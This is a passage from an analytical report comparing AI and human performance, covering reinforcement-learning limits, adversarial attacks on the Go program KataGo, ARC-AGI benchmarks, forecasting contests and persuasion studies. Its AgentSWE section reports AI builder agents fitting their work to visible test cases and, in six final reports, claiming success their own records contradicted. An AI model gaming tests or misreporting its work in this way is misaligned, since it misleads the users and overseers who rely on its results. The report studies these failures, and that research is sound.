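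Other researchers have reported new abilities after longer or better-organised training. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at the chip company NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed at on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest, but the range of solvable problems sometimes shrank on tasks the original already did well, as Yue and colleagues had found.

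*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, and that these are the problems at the edge of its ability. The paper proposes a curriculum that leads the model through easier problems to hard ones. It tests for new abilities by checking whether the model can solve problems after training that it could not solve before, given the same large number of attempts.

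The evidence does not support a general rule that reinforcement learning cannot add abilities. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their result. When they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

It is also unclear when an ability counts as already present. Given enough games, a program that plays random legal moves in the board game Go would play every game that a champion could play, but nobody would say that it already knows how to play well. Yue and colleagues limit this problem by using at most about a thousand attempts, but a success rate of one in a thousand is still useless to anyone who cannot recognise the right answer. Reliability also matters for long jobs, where errors compound. Making a rare success dependable can matter as much as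 adding a new skill in determining whether AI will surpass people at a task.

### Go programs with blind spots

Go programs have used reinforcement learning to far surpass human players, but they have a weakness that even amateurs can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free program that had learned mostly by playing against itself and was stronger than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but it lost to human amateurs.

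A player in Go captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates its position as safe until it can no longer save the ring, and then loses a large part of the board. A competent human player would normally see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

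Self-play is a plausible explanation. If neither copy of the program ever tries to surround a ring, this type of position hardly occurs even in millions of training games, so the network never learns to judge it.

An earlier version of the attack relied on a technicality in the scoring rules, and Go players objected that it had little to do with Go. That objection does not apply to the ring strategy, which wins by ordinary captures. A fairer complaint is that the adversary could practise endlessly against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. Nobody can make a frozen copy of a human champion and search it for weaknesses, so we do not know how many people have. But a person who lost this way would probably be on guard in the next game, while KataGo would remain vulnerable to the same strategy until someone retrained it.

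Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the known attack to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training new adversaries and training the program against them. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the usual convolutional network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won about 90% of their games against the first defence and about 80% against each of the others. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

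Go programs still beat people in ordinary play, but these results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that people avoid. Such mistakes matter more in detecting fraud or guarding a computer network, where attackers look for weak points every day, than in sorting photographs, where they rarely do. A high average score gives little protection if an attacker can find one failure and repeat it.

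### Agents built by AI

The tests described so far use short problems and games. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, looked for the same weakness in a long engineering task. They asked AI programming agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or fixes faults in a program. The builder received a written description of everything the finished agent had to do and two example cases for testing its work. The researchers then scored the finished agent from 0 to 100 on six unseen cases. Every finished agent used the same underlying model, so differences in the score came from what the builder had written.

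Five models each built ten agents from scratch. Of these 50 agents, 11 had a final score of at least 90 on the two visible cases. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a high score on the visible cases did almost nothing to predict how well an agent would work.

The gap between 90 and 9.9 is too large to attribute to poor generalisation alone. The unseen cases also tested requirements that the description stated but the two examples left out, so a builder that ignored part of the description would fail them. In addition, 58% of the 270 unseen test runs that the researchers traced produced no valid result, usually because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time. The other figures cover different conditions.

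| What the builders did | Visible cases | Unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Built an agent from scratch and scored at least 90 on the visible cases (11 attempts) | 90 or more | 9.9 |
| Built all ten agents again, with more time allowed per case | 70.3 | 31.5 |
| Improved an existing agent (25 attempts) | gain of 13.1 points | gain of 1.8 points |

The improvement tasks are the cleanest test of generalisation, because the visible and unseen cases came from the same collection. In 14 of the 25 attempts, the builders fitted the agent to the visible cases. One builder sorted tasks by keyword and gave the agent ready-made instructions for the types of task in the visible cases. This raised the score on visible cases by 59.4 points and lowered it on unseen ones by 15.1. Part of the average gap between visible and unseen cases probably comes from selection, though, because the version with the highest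 visible score was kept, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

The results also vary a great deal between attempts and between harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extended the same existing agent three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. GPT-5.5's agent for translating PDFs scored 21.8 when it worked in one harness and 42.8 in another. The scores show that a user who checks a finished agent on a couple of examples can be badly misled. They do not measure how far AI is behind people, because the researchers had no human programmers do the same jobs and language models graded most of the work. In 6 of the 42 final reports on new agents, the builders claimed success that their own records contradicted.

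On the PDF task, Wang and colleagues found that giving the builder two examples raised the average score on unseen cases from 0 to 34.3, but giving it four brought no further gain (33.2). In a separate comparison, asking the builder to write its own tests raised the average from 39.2 to 48.9, but three attempts per condition are too few to rule out chance.

### Whether the failures shrink, move or persist

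Models' failures on school mathematics have shrunk, but by less than the headline figures suggest. In the 2024 results, adding two conditions to a problem more than halved the small models' scores but hardly affected o1-preview, which shows a real difference between weaker and stronger models. The results from adding irrelevant remarks are weaker evidence of progress. Removing the ambiguous remarks in 2026 eliminated the fall in scores even for GPT-4o, which was in the original study, so the improvement came from the change to the test and not from newer models.

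AI systems still fail at puzzles and programming, but mostly on larger problems than before. Reasoning systems solved bigger puzzles than ordinary models before their performance collapsed. The builders in AgentSWE could write whole software systems, which the small models of 2024 could not, but they still took the shortcut of fitting their work to the examples they were given. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, shows this shift over a longer period.

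The weakness in Go has persisted despite three kinds of attempted repair, which makes it the best evidence here for a deep problem with current training methods. However, this evidence is limited to one game, neural networks trained in particular ways, and repairs that researchers had tried by 2024.

A failure shows what one system could not do under one set of conditions. Its successor may have different training data, more inference compute or a tool that makes the problem easy, such as a program that keeps track of the disks. Developers can also train directly on the kind of problem that caused the failure. If the new model then succeeds, that particular task is no longer beyond AI, even if, as Marcus could argue, the developers have only widened the space around the model's training examples.

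The reply is stronger for jobs in which new kinds of problem keep arising. The experiments do not establish how long people will keep an advantage in those jobs. To find out, researchers would have to give successive models and skilled people the same unfamiliar problems, with the same tools, before developers could train the models on those problems.

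## How long hard benchmarks lasted

The ARC-AGI series comes closer to that design than most tests. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new rules, rather than how much it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs the series and keeps the puzzles used for official scoring private. The series is now on its third version, and AI systems have reached high scores on each version faster than on the one before.

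### Puzzles on a grid

A puzzle in version 1 or 2 shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each enclosed shape with a colour. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This requires only basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, and no language or school knowledge.

People need about 30 seconds for a version 1 puzzle, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024, although language models meanwhile became far larger. In the 2024 contest, a method that kept training the network during the test reached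 53.5%. OpenAI's first reasoning systems, o1 and o3, then made rapid progress, while models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly in March 2026. The version 1 results therefore give some support to both sides, because larger pretraining runs failed to solve it, as sceptics had predicted, but new methods succeeded.

Version 2 appeared in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average. The winner of the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, scored 24%. In July 2026, sixteen months after the release, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported scores of 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1 for Anthropic's model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 95.0% and 98.5% for the company's own model.

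The foundation believes that practice explains part of these scores. Models receive the grids as numbers, but while solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those colours match the series' own code, which the instructions had not mentioned. Developers can also have a model invent puzzles of this type, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. Training on millions of these makes the type of problem familiar to a model, even though the private puzzles are still new to it.

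### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

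The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, it earns

(h/a)²

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people gets 25%, while one that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck gets 20%. Nearly equal scores can therefore reflect very different abilities.

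The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. An average participant would score well below 100%. The baseline was even stricter at launch, when it was the second-best result among the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

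The foundation also deliberately created the gap between human and AI performance at launch. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's contest, says that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A very low first score shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are in ordinary life.

The table gives scores on the foundation's minimal harness. The figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto's commentary on GPT-5.6 Sol.

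| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | before GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives the model a score of 99.9%. The two scores differ because of what the model can retain between moves. On the standard harness, it loses its hidden reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it writes. All companies' models play under these conditions, so 62.7% is the score comparable with the rest of the table. It measures both skill at the games and skill at deciding what to note.

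The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense older material when the record gets too long. The 99.9% measures what the model can do with the memory OpenAI designed for it. Even with reasoning set to "none", the model scored 96.7% on this harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points more than the model's best score on the standard harness. It also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, had printed between 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

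OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, so this figure and OpenAI's may not cover the same games. Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark is off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. This seems right. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so enabling the two settings brings the test closer to the conditions of the human players.

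The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. On the second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves.

The scoring favours machines in one respect, because it counts only actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation is not counted, so a system can compute for any length of time before each move without lowering its score. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

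Researchers also disagree about what the low early scores measured. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance mainly to perception, not planning. The foundation's paper says perception was not the obstacle, because a harness written for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one of them. With the same harness, the model still scored 0% on another. The 97.1% score is good evidence that the model could read the grid in the first game, but the harness included a human-designed strategy, so the result does not rule out perception as a difficulty in other games.

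The news site EconoTimes still gave these two figures for the model on 28 October 2026. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

### Mathematics, expert questions and computer use

The table compares three other benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-written questions from many academic fields. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can carry out tasks on a computer.

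| Benchmark | Earlier score | Latest score | Human baseline | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, original problems, at launch in July 2025 | 97.6%, corrected problems, GPT-6 Astra | none in OpenAI's results | 14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10%, without tools, at launch in January 2025 | 65.0%, with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 | none in OpenAI's results | 20 |
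| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 65.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol (not a launch score) | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra | none in OpenAI's results | about 2, between the two models |

The latest scores come from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement. The starting score for Tier 4 comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, which adds that the model later solved the only problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong systems. The change over fourteen months is large, even though the two sets of problems differ slightly. The contest described at the start of this report does not provide a human baseline for Tier 4, because it used problems from the rest of FrontierMath.

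On Humanity's Last Exam, AI Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, lists 64.7% with tools for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the best score hardly moved between then and September, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7%. The questions that systems still get wrong may require obscure knowledge, or some of the official answers may be wrong. If a tenth of them were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 90%.

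OSWorld 2.0's partial score gives credit for the finished part of a task, so an agent that completed nine of the ten steps in every task could score 90% on partial credit and 0% on full completion. OpenAI reports only the partial score, so the share of tasks the agent fully completed could be lower than the reported 72.6%. GPT-6 Astra still got further than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

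### Where people are still ahead

People still outperform AI on ARC-AGI-3 when the AI has to use the standard harness. A player who matches the human baseline on every level scores 100%, while GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%. The gap disappears when the model can keep its own reasoning, so it is due more to the test conditions than to the games.

Housework is a better example of a human lead over AI, since household robots had a 12% success rate in figures mostly from 2025. Robots are held back partly by their hands and sensors and by a shortage of recordings, whereas playing the ARC games takes only a few keys.

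AI systems also score low on many other benchmarks that don't show that people do better. GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on the science test GeneBench Pro. OpenAI gives no human scores for either, so it is unclear whether professionals given the same instructions, tools and time would do better.

Measuring how well people do on long tasks is expensive. A benchmark's makers would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work to have two skilled people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours. This is one reason good human baselines are more common for short puzzles than for long projects, where a human lead would matter more.

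### Practice, errors and units

A rising score on a published benchmark can come from a more capable model or from training aimed at the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Claude Opus 5 was the first major Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Claude Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, while ARC Prize attributes the model's gains to better reasoning. Both could be true, and the Witness results cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

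Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, added a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks in October 2026. Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of per cent overnight, while expensive American models did well. Training on the old tasks could explain the fall, but the new tasks may also be harder for cheaper models.

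Benchmarks also contain mistakes, even when experts write and check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction of errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Funding can also raise doubts. Vellum, a software company, relays Epoch AI's disclosure that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Neither the errors nor OpenAI's involvement explains a rise in scores from 5% to 97.6%, and rival models without that access reached 87.8%.

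A deeper problem is that percentage scores have no natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares them with school exams. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but nobody would say 50% better. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a per cent may matter, while a system that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would be enormously valuable.

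The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, tries to solve this with a formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. Equal steps in capability therefore bring smaller gains as the score approaches 100%.

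ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how the formula can change which of two gains looks larger. Six months of better models raised the score from 0.50% to 62.7%, and a change of harness raised it from 62.7% to 99.9%. The better models added more in percentage points (62 against 37), but the change of harness added more in the formula's units (6.4 against 5.8). Lewis objects that the curve's shape is an assumption, so the units are too. Changing the scale usually leaves the order of the models the same, but it may change how much better one model looks than another, or whether progress seems to be speeding up.

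### Faster progress where answers are easy to check

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the next six months of results.

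Three measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for models without reasoning and one, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. In a later update, Epoch AI put the rise in its index at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a program can check the answers. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, which may be too little to show a change. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check.

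Lewis adds that the agreement between the measures may be weaker evidence than it seems. Benchmark makers choose questions that distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how they design tests could change the trend in several measures at once.

Optimists can still use this record to make a strong case against calling the next hard benchmark a permanent limit. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before scores rose quickly, ARC-AGI-2 lasted little more than a year, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 62.7% in half a year. The designers of these tests were trying to find what AI could not do, and they kept the scoring tasks private.

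Sceptics reply that all these tests had to be easy to score. A benchmark needs a correct answer, a winning position or a program that can check whether the job is done, and reinforcement learning needs the same. According to the foundation's own paper, reasoning systems can automate work where the model has knowledge of the field and receives exact feedback. The benchmarks that AI has mastered are therefore a sample of the tasks on which present methods should do best.

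Easy scoring helps progress but does not guarantee it. Humanity's Last Exam has answers that are easy to check, yet its top score stalled, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 were meant to be unfamiliar. The benchmark record still gives good reason to expect AI to master other tasks with quick and reliable scoring, including many that look impossible today, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks whose results depend on later events or on how other people respond.

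## Direct contests in forecasting, persuasion and writing

No program can immediately check a forecast, an attempt at persuasion or a short story. A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, persuasion depends on how someone else reacts, and readers decide whether a story is good. If quick scoring explains much of AI's recent progress, people will probably keep their lead longest on tasks like these.

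Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep up on two of these tasks for a different reason, which is that skilled people are already close to the irreducible error. They also think that speed, which decides chess, matters little here. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They considered this especially likely when the people work in teams or have simple automated tools.

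Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is not fully precise. They don't say how large a lead would be "meaningful" or how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. For example, forecasters are often poorly calibrated (events they call 60% likely happen more or less often than that), and persuaders run out of patience. An AI system that won only because it was better calibrated or more patient might not count against their prediction.

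### Measuring a forecast against chance

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is p, the forecaster's expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error.

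| True chance of the event | Expected score of a perfect forecaster | Expected score of a forecast 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The "true chance" here means the chance given the available information. Like the R* ceiling in the section on proofs, it changes when a forecaster has better information, such as a party's private polls.

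A difference of 0.01 is hard to detect. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who said 60% scores 0.07 worse than one who correctly said 70% when it happens, and 0.13 better when it doesn't. The difference averages 0.01 in the perfect forecaster's favour, with a standard deviation of about 0.092 across questions. It takes about 340 independent questions for 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, the perfect forecaster would pass that threshold only about half the time. Real contests need still more questions, because one war can determine the answers to several questions about oil prices, elections and sanctions at once.

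### The forecasting record

Three contests in 2026 compared AI systems with good human forecasters, and each tested something different.

| Contest | Human side | AI side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Superforecasters' predictions from 2024 | Any system, with any tools | No significant difference |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Anyone who entered | Any bot that entered | AI first, second and fifth |
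| Metaculus professionals against bots, summer 2026 | Ten professionals, combined | The ten best bots, combined | Bots behind by 0.26 points a question, p = 0.935 |

Superforecasters are people with the best records in large forecasting tournaments. According to a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, their predictions of which events would happen were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters' were 60 days ahead.

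The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's benchmark includes both dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions, which come from sites where people forecast or bet on events. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several language models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often involve judgement about one-off events.

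On the whole benchmark, the test for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time. They may still differ, because the test could easily miss a small difference. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It has to extrapolate from those to today's questions, which gets less reliable over time.

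Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* puts more emphasis on this weakness. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. In 2024, the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. A randomised trial found that teams consistently do better than individuals. A median of separate forecasts captures some of the benefit of a group, but none of what members learn by arguing with each other. Since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is especially about teams, parity on ForecastBench does not refute it.

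Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the betting markets. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A system that copies prices can score well without any judgement, and it will repeat the market's mistakes. Good Judgment argues that people can beat the market, and gives the American central bank's rate cut of September 2025 as an example. Before the decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while markets were in the low 90s and an AI system was below 90%. But a single event is very weak evidence, because a forecast of 100% always scores best when the likely outcome happens.

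The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Questions in the summer of 2026 included the price of Brent crude oil and whether states would restrict data centres. The Hindustan Times reports that one Texan, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the spring cup, people had come first and second and a bot third.

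The scoring rewards entrants who are close to the right answer for longest, which helps a bot that can revise its forecasts day and night. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best. In his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. He has since worked with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

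The closest thing to a fair match is the series in which professional forecasters ("Pros") chosen by Metaculus answer the same questions as bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It picks the ten bots that did best on other questions, so that a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combines each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median. In spring 2026, both sides answered the same 99 questions.

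The score is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means one side gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.22 times as high as the other side did. For a gap of 0.26 points, the ratio is only 1.003.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
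| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its interval, derived from the reported p-value of 0.935, is wide enough to include a modest lead for either side. Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. Wilson also reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points, so combining more systems does not help when most of them are weak.

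As of December 2026, the prediction about forecasting has not failed, since AI has not shown a clear lead over a team of professionals. But the bots were 20 points behind the team only a year and a half earlier, and Metaculus (2026) projected in February that they could pass it by mid-2027. The match only partly tests the prediction, because many of its questions are about subjects such as Tesla's deliveries rather than geopolitics.

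AI forecasts are already much cheaper and faster than human ones. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A professional human forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. A client who needs a thousand forecasts may therefore prefer AI even if the best people are slightly more accurate.

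AI systems can also practise on past events in a way that people cannot. Developers can give a model only the information available before an event, have it forecast the outcome, then change its instructions and run it again on the same question. This gives feedback in minutes on events that took months to unfold. The method is harder to use for questions about the distant future, since few suitable records exist.

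People may still be ahead on other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Specialists Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these. Policy advice often requires a causal forecast, which is harder still. A party might win an election because the economy was already bad, so a link between its victory and a later recession would not show that the victory caused the recession. AI is also known to be weak at forecasting AI progress.

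### How much room is left above the best people

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* presents Daniel Reeves's argument that AI should level off around professional forecasters' score because people are near the limit of what anyone can predict. Scott Alexander gives his reasons for doubting this, and thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

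Reeves relies on a 2010 study he co-wrote, which compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. For American football, the model used little more than home advantage and each team's record of wins and losses, yet the markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller. For film revenues, it was about 6% smaller. If thousands of people with money at stake can barely improve on a simple formula, perhaps most of the remaining error is due to chance.

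Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable by using salary limits and drafts to keep the teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a game with an obvious winner. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and repeated the calculation for games between winning and losing teams. The errors on those games were 13.0 points for the best market and 13.5 for the simple model, so the market's advantage was still small.

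The comparison with geopolitics is stronger evidence for Alexander. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better. Markets scored about 0.21 in the sports data, while the Pros scored about 0.12 on Metaculus questions, many of them geopolitical. World events are evidently easier to predict than football. But the comparison does not show how much of the Pros' remaining 0.12 is irreducible, which is the point in dispute.

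To estimate how good AI might become at forecasting, Alexander uses three analogies with past improvements. He expresses each as a score on a scale where professional superforecasters get about 35, the best human team 40–50 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then estimates the probability that an AI with each score would give, on average, to events that a market puts at 50% and that do happen. The last column converts his estimates into Brier scores, assuming the forecasts are well calibrated. The market's score would be 0.25.

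| Assumed size of AI's gain over people | Score on Alexander's scale | Probability given to the event | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain from simple models to markets in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| The gain from professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful team | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| The gain from top human chess players to computers | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

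These gains would be worth a lot to anyone who makes many decisions or bets, even though they look small. If the better forecaster moved each 50% question to either 36% or 64%, which matches the first row, a contest would need about 180 questions for the gain to reach two standard errors. A gain as large as the one from chess would need only about 50. The matches between bots and Pros can therefore rule out an enormous lead for AI, but a lead of the smaller size could go unnoticed for several seasons.

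The analogies do not establish where the ceiling is. Each depends on the assumption that AI will add as much as some earlier improvement did, and Alexander acknowledges that he guessed some of the figures, using rough calculations and help from AI. Chess is a particularly doubtful guide because both players can see everything that matters on the board, whereas a forecaster cannot see what a president will decide next month, and the president may not have decided yet.

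Some forecasting has a hard limit. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow so quickly. No one has calculated a comparable limit for politics, where it probably differs from question to question. The best evidence on whether people have reached it will come from AI systems. If these clearly outperform the Pros, people were not at the limit. If their accuracy levels off, the cause could be the limit itself or a shared weakness, since most of the bots use the same few language models and read the same news.

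### Persuading people

AI has done much better against people in persuasion experiments than in forecasting contests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with ordinary online workers, the most persuasive of those workers, and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

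The researchers gave the debaters several advantages. The debaters could choose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and everyone else had to use the same ones. They received £30 an hour to research the issues beforehand and spent an average of eight hours doing so. They could also win prizes and earned a bonus of about £8.50 per conversation. Their bonuses averaged £159 in total, which works out at about 19 conversations each.

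Some of the best debaters in the world moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI moved them by about 12.9 points, or about one and a half times as much. The difference was 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).
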